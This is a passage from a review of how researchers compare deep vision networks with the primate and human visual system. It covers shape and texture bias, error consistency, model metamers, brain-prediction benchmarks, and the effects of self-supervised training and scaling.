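Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between accurate prediction and identifying the mechanism. This seems to contradict Avitan and Golan, but the two teams ran different tests. Thobani and colleagues mainly checked whether a method could match the same area across individuals and tell different areas apart, whereas Avitan and Golan checked whether it could find the right network in a set of networks all fitted to the same human choices. A method could distinguish V1 from V4 and still confuse ResNet18 with CORnet-S. The simulated species does not rule this out, because all its members had the same design.

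### Which parts of the brain's response a network predicts

A single score also doesn't show which parts of the brain's activity a network gets right. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) break the match down using fMRI recordings from eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times. For each brain area, they split the repeated viewings into two halves and predicted one half from the other. Voxel patterns that recurred reliably are part of the area's reproducible response. These patterns, or dimensions, were few, and the first three held 88.6% of the total weight on average.

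The researchers then predicted the area's activity from a network, or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each reproducible dimension the predictions covered. Coverage ranges from 0, when the predictions miss the dimension, to 1, when they capture all of it. They call the list of coverage scores a recovery profile. Predictions from other people's brains, which set a human standard for networks to meet, covered 0.959 of the first dimension and a weighted average of 0.868 across the first ten.

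The recovery profiles often differed even when the usual scores were nearly equal. In 29 comparisons, a trained network and an untrained network of the same design predicted an area almost equally well, with accuracies that differed by an average of only 0.0024. In 23 of these, the networks' recovery profiles differed more than the profiles did in 90% of comparisons between equally accurate human brains. The trained network had better coverage in 21 of those 23.

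Training on ImageNet had made these networks more like the brain in a way that the standard score missed. The same result counts against reading a high score as a sign of shared computation, because networks with random weights had reached that score too. But Nakamura and colleagues studied only V1 to V4, where untrained networks do comparatively well, and not IT. Telling a trained network from an untrained one is also much easier than telling two trained designs apart. Nakamura and colleagues treat good coverage as evidence about one area and one set of images, not as proof that a whole network is brain-like.

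### Whether brain and network change in the same way

Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, compares changes between images instead of individual images. Between a picture of an animal and a picture of a tool, for example, brain activity changes in some direction, and so does a network's activity. Kamitani asks whether the brain's change, once translated into the network's units, matches the network's own change. The "transformations" here are differences between pictures, not the steps by which either system processes a picture.

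The test needs an independent description of each change. Kamitani takes it from a third system, such as a language model's encoding of the captions, and writes it as Δ. One linear map, Φ_B, predicts the brain's change from Δ, and another, Φ_M, predicts the network's. A third map, η, translates brain activity into network activity. The violation score is

average ‖η(Φ_B(Δ)) − Φ_M(Δ)‖ / the same average with the pairs shuffled.

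Kamitani computes it in both directions and takes the mean. Perfect agreement gives 0, and chance gives 1.

In a toy example, an imaginary brain encodes five properties of an object: two position coordinates, size, angle and colour. One model keeps only the position, and the other keeps only the size, angle and colour. A standard measure, canonical correlation analysis, gives both models 0.99. RSA gives them 0.57 and 0.72 but doesn't show what each one lacks. The test's violation scores do show this. The position model scores 0.02 for changes in position and about 0.57 for changes in the other properties, and the other model has the reverse pattern.

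Kamitani then compared three networks with fMRI recordings from five people. The networks and brains agreed best on changes between animate and inanimate things, with an average violation score of 0.39 (lower scores mean closer agreement). Of the six main properties, a measure of texture came next at 0.52, and an object's real-world size scored 0.72. Agreement on changes in brightness and fine detail was best between early visual areas and early layers, while agreement on animacy was best between higher visual areas and deep layers.

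Scores above 0.5 need caution. In the toy example, a model that had lost all five properties scored about 0.58, so a similar score on real data may reflect little or no agreement, even though chance is nominally 1. The results also depend on the third system. Kamitani used three different systems in this role, and only one could represent all six properties adequately. That one had learned from human judgements of similarity, so it already contains information about how people see.

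Animacy is the safest finding, since it had the lowest score in all five people and held up with every choice of third system. It does little to identify a computation, however, because AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer passed or failed the test together despite having very different internal steps. The choice among these networks accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in the scores, while the kind of change accounted for about 34%.

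## Experiments that compare what people and networks do with the same images

The two XOR networks gave the same outputs for every input in the task and differed only at (0.5, 0.5), which the task never used. Unusual images can reveal differences between a brain and a network in the same way. If people identify dogs by their outline and a network identifies them by their coat, they will give different answers for a picture with a whippet's outline and a poodle's curls. Neuroscientists have long used unnatural images for this reason. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that the discovery of simple and complex cells depended on artificial bars.

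The choice of images can determine whether an experiment finds differences between networks. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested six networks with the same architecture but different training against the judgements of 864 people, who arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. For computer-generated frontal faces picked at random, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than any other. The researchers then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks' predictions disagreed. On those pairs, four networks predicted the judgements clearly better than the other two, and even the best fell further short of the noise ceiling than before. More varied, photorealistic faces revealed differences between some of the networks without any such search.

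### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment of this kind put an elephant's skin on a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. (CNN is short for convolutional neural network.) From 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures they made 1,280 images in which shape and texture pointed to different categories. Participants saw each image for a fraction of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither cue. The researchers scored people and networks by their shape bias,

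n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% when shown the cat with elephant skin.

The same paper suggests why a network trained on ImageNet can rely on texture. The researchers tested networks called BagNets, which combine evidence from small patches but cannot relate distant parts of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a dog, a BagNet had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using overall shape, which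 counts against the premise that few computations do the task well. When the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, the BagNet's score fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached a shape bias of 81%, so its architecture had not forced it to rely on texture.

Larger networks have since come closer to the human shape bias. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape bias of 0.87 for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights, and 0.60 for a version of OpenCLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, scores 0.99, slightly above people's 0.96. Its score had encouraged the idea that generating images makes a network see as people do.

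Wolff and colleagues attribute Imagen's shape bias to low image resolution. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When they slightly blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 with no change to its weights. The network applied the same steps to a blurrier picture, so a human-level shape bias is poor evidence of a human-like computation.

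### Whether the networks were biased towards texture at all

Some researchers now doubt the original finding even for older networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point to three faults in the cue-conflict images and procedure. The borrowed textures also contained colour and bits of shape. They covered both the object and the background, so the texture's category took up more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have biased them towards shape.

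Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and a conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the altered pictures. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each kept.

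| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the researchers cut each image into 36 squares and shuffled them, but only a fifth when they reduced the texture. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have lost little accuracy. The researchers conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence.

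Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulations are imperfect. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds straight edges that no natural object has. The team also selected most of the images because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which may favor similar networks.

Part of the dispute is about what the word "texture" means. The 2018 study counted a picture packed with bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, so what one group calls texture overlaps with what the other calls local shape. Whichever term is used, the older networks depended on small-scale structure much more than people do, and this difference has nearly disappeared in CLIP.

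Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to both the images and the score. When people identified the textures in the original images, their agreement with one another was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shapes. The shape bias is a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. When the researchers used fewer and fewer bits to store each number in several ResNets, the networks recognized images less accurately but their shape bias went up.

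The replacement test uses 6,000 cleaner images and scores shape and texture separately. If the correct category comes r-th in the network's ranking of all its categories, the network scores 1/r for that image. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, or essentially no preference, on the new one. But the new test presents each cue alone, in different sets of categories, so it measures how well a network can use each cue by itself. A ResNet-50 could score 0.49 on it and still follow texture when the two cues conflict, for example by classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

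### Failing on the same pictures

Asking which cue wins requires a hypothesis about what the cues are. Error consistency needs none. It measures whether two observers get the same pictures wrong, whatever the reason. If observer i is right on a proportion pᵢ of the pictures and observer j on pⱼ, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a proportion

c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

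of them. Error consistency compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ is 0 when the person's and the network's errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. If a person is right on 90% of the pictures and a network is right on 80%, chance alone would make them both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%, so they would agree on 74%. If they agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.23.

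Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied this measure to the cue-conflict images. The average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, and between people and AlexNet, which was eight years old by then, it was slightly higher at 0.080. For the recurrent network CORnet-S it was only 0.066, even though CORnet-S had topped the Brain-Score ranking of networks by similarity to the brain.

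The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks' errors were far more alike than two people's are. Because CORnet-S is recurrent and ResNet-50 is not, similar errors evidently do not require the same sequence of steps. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different procedures but always return the same result. They consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

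Even as a necessary condition, agreement between a network and people should be judged against the κ that people reach with each other. Two people presumably recognise objects in much the same way, but their κ is only about a third because attention lapses and cells are noisy. The observers being compared should also be about equally accurate. In the example above, the person and the network can agree on at most 90% of the pictures, which caps κ at 0.62 however alike their processing is.

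Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, gave the measure a more intuitive meaning. For two equally accurate observers, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it produced the rest independently. They also added confidence intervals to earlier results for 52 networks. People were still more consistent with each other than networks were with people, although some of this gap arises because networks differ from people in accuracy more than people differ from each other. The differences between networks were much less certain, since every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score's version of the test, any of ten networks could have been in second place.

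The blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues narrowed that gap considerably. They used a benchmark of 17 experiments with altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise.

| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |

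A blur chosen because it gives the best score might merely exploit quirks of the benchmark, so the researchers also filtered the images with a curve, measured in 1979, of how well people see coarse and fine patterns shown briefly. This gave 0.365, almost the same result. People in the benchmark saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to take in much fine detail, while the networks received all of it. Much of the apparent difference in strategy therefore came from this difference in available detail.

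Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest possible error consistency at each level of accuracy. It peaks at 0.674 for a classifier that is right 67% of the time and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%, because a network that makes almost no mistakes cannot make many of the mistakes people make. Low consistency in a very accurate network is therefore partly a result of how few errors it makes. Only harder images, on which people and networks fail about equally often, would show whether their processing differs.

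### Images made by working backwards from a network

Researchers can search systematically for images that a network and a person respond to differently, rather than guessing which ones will work. The calculus used to adjust a network's weights during training can also be used to adjust an image's pixels while the weights stay fixed.

An adversarial image is one altered just enough to change a network's answer, such as the panda that a network labels a gibbon although it looks unchanged to people. Such alterations can also affect human vision, contrary to what researchers generally assumed for several years. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that images built to fool several networks also led people to make more errors when they saw them only for a moment. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations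 influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither contained one. People chose the version altered to make networks see a cat more often than chance, even when no pixel's value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 256.

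Some of what influences a network's answer therefore also influences people's, which would be surprising if the two had no features in common. The effect on people is much smaller, though. The alteration completely changes the network's answer, while people lean only slightly one way when forced to choose and would never call the picture a cat.

The opposite procedure looks for a large change that makes no difference to the network. In the study of colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They took a natural image x₀, recorded the activity a(x₀) it evoked at one stage of a network, and started again from random noise x. A program then adjusted the pixels of x step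 by step to reduce

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖

until the two patterns of activity were almost the same. Later stages receive nothing except what this stage passes on, so they match as well, and so does the network's answer.

A metamer is an image made to produce nearly the same responses as a natural image at one stage of a network. If people's visual systems ignored the same differences as the network, people would recognise a dog's metamer as a dog. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals, but recognition fell from stage to stage in all ten networks tested. At the last stages, many metamers looked like noise, and accuracy was close to the roughly 6% expected from guessing among the 16 categories offered. The first five networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score at predicting neural activity, so a high score did not rule out this failure. Networks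 trained without labels failed too. Some changes in training or design made metamers easier to recognise, but in every network those from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural images.

Each network also ignores some differences between images that other networks detect. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Two networks with high error consistency can therefore fail on the same sketches and silhouettes but still disagree about images that researchers would be unlikely to include in a test.

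The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi require brain and network to agree only on the inputs that belong to the task. These metamers look like coloured noise and never occur in nature, so they are not among those inputs and do not refute the theorems. But this defence limits the analogy to natural images, and a neuroscientist who wanted to use the network in place of the brain would have to check that each new stimulus was natural enough.

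People can also miss differences that a network responds to. In *MAME* (2026), Kamao, Ono and colleagues started from a natural picture and changed it along directions taken from a network's activity until participants could just tell it from the original. Participants were less sensitive to changes in an early layer's features than to changes in late layers' features. The researchers concluded that the network matched human vision less well for low-level features. This is compatible with the earlier result from Feather and colleagues, who measured which pictures people can name, whereas *MAME* measured which changes people can see. The comparison between layers depends on how one scales a change in each layer. It also comes from a single network, which had undergone adversarial training, in which engineers alter the training images to fool the network and teach it to give the right answer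 anyway.

### The parts of a picture that people rely on

Two observers can give the same answer about an image while relying on different parts of it. To find out which parts matter to people, researchers at Brown University built ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a network to recognise objects by marking the parts that identify them. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) reports that players covered about a quarter of ImageNet. They marked animals' faces, and the wheels and headlights of cars. One vision transformer relied partly on the grass to recognise a hare, while people marked almost nothing except its head.

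The researchers make a comparable map for a network by computing how much a slight change in each pixel would change its answer. They then smooth the map and correlate it with the human one. Linsley and colleagues found that agreement at first rose with accuracy on ImageNet. It peaked in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps captured about half of the variance in the human maps, and dropped steeply in more accurate networks. The networks' ability to predict IT activity declines in a similar way. The more accurate networks relied more on background textures, and sometimes on text labels or watermarks in the picture.

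Both kinds of map are indirect. Players marked what they believed would help a pupil, which may not be what their own visual systems used. Still, different players marked similar places, and people classified briefly shown objects more accurately from these parts than from the parts that catch the eye. There is a more serious doubt about the network's map, because adversarial training limits how much small pixel changes can alter the network's answer, and the map measures that same sensitivity. Some of the ResNet-50's lead may therefore come from how the researchers draw the maps. This would not explain the hare and the grass, or why agreement kept falling among the more accurate networks.

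### The dispute over benchmarks

Psychologists routinely alter images in their experiments, but the rankings that made networks famous as models of the brain rarely depend on such changes. A group led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, including Malhotra, focused on this in a long 2022 critique, *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They distinguish controlled experiments, which change one thing to test a hypothesis, from what they call prediction-based experiments, which score a model on a varied collection of images. They argue that a high score on ordinary photographs does not show whether the model used shape, colour or texture.

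Brain-Score even discards controls from the original experiments. One set of its IT recordings comes from an experiment that systematically varied the size, position and orientation of objects, but each network gets a single score averaged over all of them. It does the same with behavioural data collected to compare photographs with line drawings, among many other manipulations, so a network that failed on every line drawing could offset those failures with better results in other conditions.

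Bowers and colleagues also claim that networks explain almost nothing that psychologists have discovered about vision. For instance, people perceive an object as parts in a particular arrangement, but current networks do not, even after training designed to teach them to do so. An older model called JIM accounts for people's sensitivity to how parts fit together, though it can only process simple line drawings. Brain-Score cannot properly rank such a model because the model cannot recognise photographs.

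The journal printed replies from many vision researchers. Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network refutes only that network. Linsley and Serre agreed that the mismatch with human vision is widespread and getting worse, but attributed this to the images and goals used in training, since networks became more human-like when the training included ClickMe maps. They also saw no viable alternative to deep networks that rivals people on visual tasks. Other commentators insisted that a model of vision must at least process images, and some accused the critics of wanting to abandon networks altogether.

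Bowers and colleagues deny this in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (DNN stands for deep neural network). Their original article had recommended, among other approaches, adapting standard networks to explain psychological findings. They object to requiring that a model recognise photographs. That ability is "a perk, not a barrier to entry", they write, and a model that explains how people perceive parts can be valuable without it. They also see little evidence yet that networks will become good models with the right training.

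The critics' claim of "almost nothing" now looks too strong. Burgert and colleagues ran the kind of controlled experiment the critics ask for, and CLIP came within a few percentage points of people in every condition. But the experiment covered only one set of manipulations, and it does not address the evidence about parts and their arrangement.

The reply about a language of hypotheses is correct, but it protects the argument from human labels less than it seems to. If a failure is evidence only about a particular network with particular training, so is a success. The argument from human labels predicts that a network which learns to name photographs as people do will end up doing it the way the brain does. Many of the networks that failed these tests had learned to name photographs this way from ImageNet. A future network with different training may pass, but its success would be evidence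 for whatever replaced the labels.

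## Experiments that vary one ingredient of training at a time

If a future network passes the tests that ImageNet-trained networks failed, researchers will want to know which part of its training was responsible. They cannot learn this from surveys of existing networks, so they also run controlled experiments. They train several networks that differ in one ingredient, such as the labels, images, number of weights or architecture, and compare them all with the same brain recordings.

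### What a label can carry

A choice among 1,000 equally likely categories carries log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels therefore contain at most 1.6 megabytes of information. The images, at AlexNet's input size, take up about 190 gigabytes uncompressed.

Even those 10 bits are mostly about the photograph. Since an independent check found 99.7% of sampled labels correct, somebody who already knows the right category learns at most

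H(0.003) + 0.003 × log₂ 999 ≈ 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 bits

more from the label. Here H(0.003) is the information in learning whether the label is wrong, and the other term covers which wrong category it names. A labeller's personal way of seeing has to fit into that 0.06 bits. The labels do pass on a human decision about which differences between pictures matter, for example between 120 breeds of dog, but ImageNet's organisers took those distinctions from WordNet.

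### Training without labels

Self-supervised training replaces the label with a comparison. A program makes several altered views of each photograph, for example by cropping it in different places and changing its brightness. It then adjusts the weights so that views of one photograph evoke similar activity and views of different photographs do not. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, use a compact version of this. They scale the pattern of activity for each view to length 1, average the patterns for all views of one photograph, and put the averages for many photographs side by side in a table C. The loss is

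L = −‖C‖∗,

where ‖C‖∗, the nuclear norm, is large when the columns of the table are long and point in different directions. If two views evoke the same pattern, their average has length 1, but if the patterns are at right angles it has length 0.71. Two averages of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 when they are at right angles and only 1.41 when they coincide. The loss is therefore lowest when the network ignores the differences between views and keeps photographs apart. Nobody has to name anything.

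In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues compared this kind of training with labelled training, using recordings from single cells in monkeys. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, networks that had learned to tell individual pictures apart predicted responses in V1, V4 and IT as well as networks that had learned categories. Other label-free tasks, such as reconstructing the input, predicting the next frame of a video and colouring in grey pictures, gave worse predictions. When Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on video from cameras worn by babies, the predictions were only a little weaker.

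Later work supports the same conclusion. *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* compared two ResNet50 networks, one trained with labels and one without. The one trained without labels predicted human brain activity equally well or slightly better in several visual areas. The human ventral stream also has regions that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, units with such preferences emerged in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet images without their labels.

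Yerxa and colleagues also did without the error signals that backpropagation sends from the last layer to the first. They divided an AlexNet into three stages, meant to correspond to V1, V2 and V4, and trained each on its own loss. They used short artificial videos made by panning and zooming across ImageNet photographs, and each later stage received a larger patch and a longer stretch of video. The trained network predicted recordings from macaque cells (102 in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4) better than an AlexNet trained with labels did. Letting error signals pass between the stages made the predictions slightly worse.

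With a classifier added on top of its V2 stage, this network was much less accurate on ImageNet than the one trained with labels. It was more accurate on sketches, silhouettes and other altered pictures, where its choices and errors were also closer to people's. The study included no recordings from IT, where one would expect category labels to matter most, but in the earlier comparisons, which did include IT, networks trained without labels did no worse.

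Training with labels may produce especially poor models of some animals' visual systems. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that the best networks for mice predicted the brain 90% as well as one mouse predicts another, compared with 56% for a deep network trained with labels. But the best networks were also shallower and received blurrier images, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the labels.

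The networks resembled the brain even when trained without labels, which is strong evidence against the imitation version of the argument. People may still influence these networks through the photographs, since somebody chose to take each one in ImageNet and decided what to include in it.

### Richer signals from people

Labels may record too little about human vision. If so, a more detailed record could help where labels do not. Linsley and colleagues tested this with a method they call harmonization. The network learns ImageNet's labels as usual, but its loss also grows with the mismatch between people's ClickMe map of each photograph and the network's own map. Even a crude map that marks each square of a 7-by-7 grid as useful or not can carry up to 49 bits, about five times as much as a label.

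Harmonized networks predicted IT responses significantly better than before, and they reacted to adversarial changes more like people do. Human data can therefore make a network more brain-like, but it is less clear which information in the maps helps. The maps train the network to rely on the hare rather than the grass. IT cells also respond more to objects than to backgrounds, so the improvement might come only from focusing on the object. Training a network in the same way, but with plain object outlines in place of the maps, would show whether people's choice of parts adds anything.

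In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) kept the labels and changed the quality of the pictures. Newborns see little detail, weak colours and only strong contrasts. The researchers had reason to think that this slow start matters, because children who have had cataracts removed can have lasting trouble recognising how parts fit together. They combined decades of measurements of how vision develops from birth to age 25 and degraded the training pictures to match. In one version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life. During training, they gradually reduced the blur, strengthened the colours, and lowered a threshold that removed weaker patterns of light and dark.

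A ResNet-50 trained on sharp pictures throughout had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. With the infant-like diet, one version reached a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65%. Another, tuned for shape with some loss of accuracy, reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range. Contrast mattered most: in a set of experiments where the full diet gave a shape bias of 0.85, the development of contrast sensitivity alone gave 0.73 and the development of sharpness alone gave 0.41. The order of the pictures also contributed, because the network relied less on shape when the researchers shuffled the same degradations.

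Lu and colleagues tested every network on sharp pictures, so blurring at test time cannot explain these results. Such blurring had given OpenCLIP a human-like shape bias without any change to the network. Lu and colleagues' networks also did better on a separate test, in which the arrangement of a whole scene forms a shape such as an animal's outline. The most shape-biased version recognised 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

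These results concern behaviour, so they don't show whether the training diet also improves the match to IT. They do weaken the premise that human labels lead a network to the human solution. Networks with the same design, photographs and labels differed in whether they relied mainly on texture or on shape, so the labels cannot have determined which they used.

### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

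Without labels, researchers can train a network on pictures that nobody has sorted into everyday categories, including pictures of things invisible to the naked eye. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a family of self-supervised vision transformers, from scratch. Five versions, ranging from 21 million to 7 billion weights, learned from 1.7 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The other three had 300 million weights each, and each learned from 10 million pictures of a single kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

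The researchers compared the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people who had each looked at 10,000 everyday scenes, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people. MEG tracks the brain's magnetic fields over time from outside the head. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Two other scores test whether early layers best match areas near V1 and the earliest responses, while late layers match more distant areas and later responses.

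For the largest network, the mean fMRI encoding score was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after. These values are low because they average over many voxels, some outside the visual areas. The trained network reached 0.45 at the best voxel. The encoding score rose halfway to its final value in about the first 2% of training.

Before training, the network's layers did not follow the brain's order, and the deepest layers best predicted fast, low-level responses. After training, a layer's position had a correlation of 0.96 with the time at which it best matched the MEG recordings. Stacking layers was therefore not enough to produce the brain's order in this design. The correlation between a layer's position and its best match's distance from V1 was only about 0.4, although distance is a crude measure of an area's place in the hierarchy.

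More weights helped a little:

| Version | Weights | Mean encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by about 11%. The network with 7 billion weights scored 0.09, below the other four networks. Its average may not be directly comparable with theirs, but there is no evidence here that growing beyond a billion weights helps.

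Training on satellite or cell images also made the networks more brain-like on all three scores, though less so than training on everyday photographs, which had an advantage in most brain areas, including V1. Raugel and colleagues infer that the three kinds of image share some basic statistics, and that these are enough to start off the early stages of vision. One would expect this if brains and networks adapt to a common visual world.

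Part of that advantage may come from the test, because the people in the scanner were looking at everyday photographs and only one of the three networks had learned from that kind of picture. Showing people satellite images as well would reveal how much this matters. The choice of training images also made a difference when networks were trained with labels. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025), networks trained on pictures of places matched monkey recordings less well than networks trained on ImageNet, and training on handwritten digits had almost no effect.

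### Whether larger networks keep improving

Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks, most of them with labels, while varying the design, the number of weights and the number of pictures per category. They compared each network with macaque recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and with the objects that people tend to confuse. They then fitted a curve to each score S as a function of C, the amount of computation used in training:

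- Behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)
- Brain recordings: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

C is in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The curve for behaviour approaches a perfect score of 1, while the curve for brain recordings levels off at 0.48. But ten times as much computation removes only 13% of the remaining gap in behaviour, and halving that gap takes about 100,000 times as much. The predicted perfect score is also an extrapolation far beyond the networks trained for the study.

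Adding training images improved the match to the brain more than adding weights did. For the best overall match, the number of images should grow roughly as C^0.7 and the number of weights as C^0.3, where C is training compute. The benefit of scaling was largest for behaviour, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. ResNets trained by self-supervision, without labels, showed the same plateau for brain recordings and the same continued rise for behaviour.

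So one controlled study found a small gain from size, the other found a plateau, and surveys had found that IT prediction declines among the most accurate networks. The main differences are these:

| | Raugel and colleagues | Gokce and Schrimpf | Linsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | One self-supervised family | Over 600, mostly trained with labels | Existing networks of many kinds |
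| What increased | Weights | Weights and pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| Recordings | Human fMRI and MEG | Macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT | Macaque IT |
| Result for brain activity | Small gain | Plateau | Rise, then decline |

The small gain is consistent with the plateau. In the table of DINOv3 sizes, each doubling of the weights added about 0.0025 between Small and Base, 0.0022 between Base and Large, and 0.0011 between Large and Giant. The gains shrink as expected near a plateau, though rounding makes the exact values uncertain. Increasing model size mainly improved the match to areas such as those in the prefrontal cortex, which the monkey benchmark does not include, and did little for V1 and V2. The choice of areas could therefore explain most of the remaining difference, even if the species do not differ. The training objective does not seem to be responsible, since the self-supervised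 ResNets also reached a plateau.

The decline is harder to explain. Gokce and Schrimpf used the same IT recordings as the Brain-Score analysis that found it, along with a similar regression, so neither the species nor the measure can account for the disagreement, but differences between the networks can. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs from scratch, in most cases on one or two million labelled pictures. Many of the networks in the surveys are far more accurate and were first trained on huge collections of pictures from the internet. The decline may begin beyond the range of the controlled experiments, or it may come from something that engineers changed while pursuing accuracy. Within the controlled range, the match with IT improved with accuracy and then levelled off.

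Networks' behaviour became more like people's in one study and less like it in another because the studies measured different things. Larger networks increasingly confuse the same objects as people do, but the most accurate networks rely on parts of the picture that people consider unimportant.

The plateau counts against the argument from function to computation. If learning to copy people's answers led a network to the brain's internal steps, closer agreement in behaviour should bring a closer match to brain activity. Over much of the range that Gokce and Schrimpf studied, agreement in behaviour kept growing while the match to brain activity hardly changed.

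### What networks can do before any training

Gokce and Schrimpf also found that ResNets and EfficientNets, which are fully convolutional, matched the recordings fairly well with random weights. Vision transformers started much lower and needed more training, but all the designs ended at similar levels. An untrained network's score comes from its architecture and from the regression that fits it to the brain.

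Researchers have long disagreed about how much training contributes to the match between networks and the brain. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, argued from experiments with AlexNet that the architecture contributes more than the learned weights. Storrs and colleagues found a substantial effect of learning when they compared nine network designs with human inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The trained versions accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than the untrained ones.

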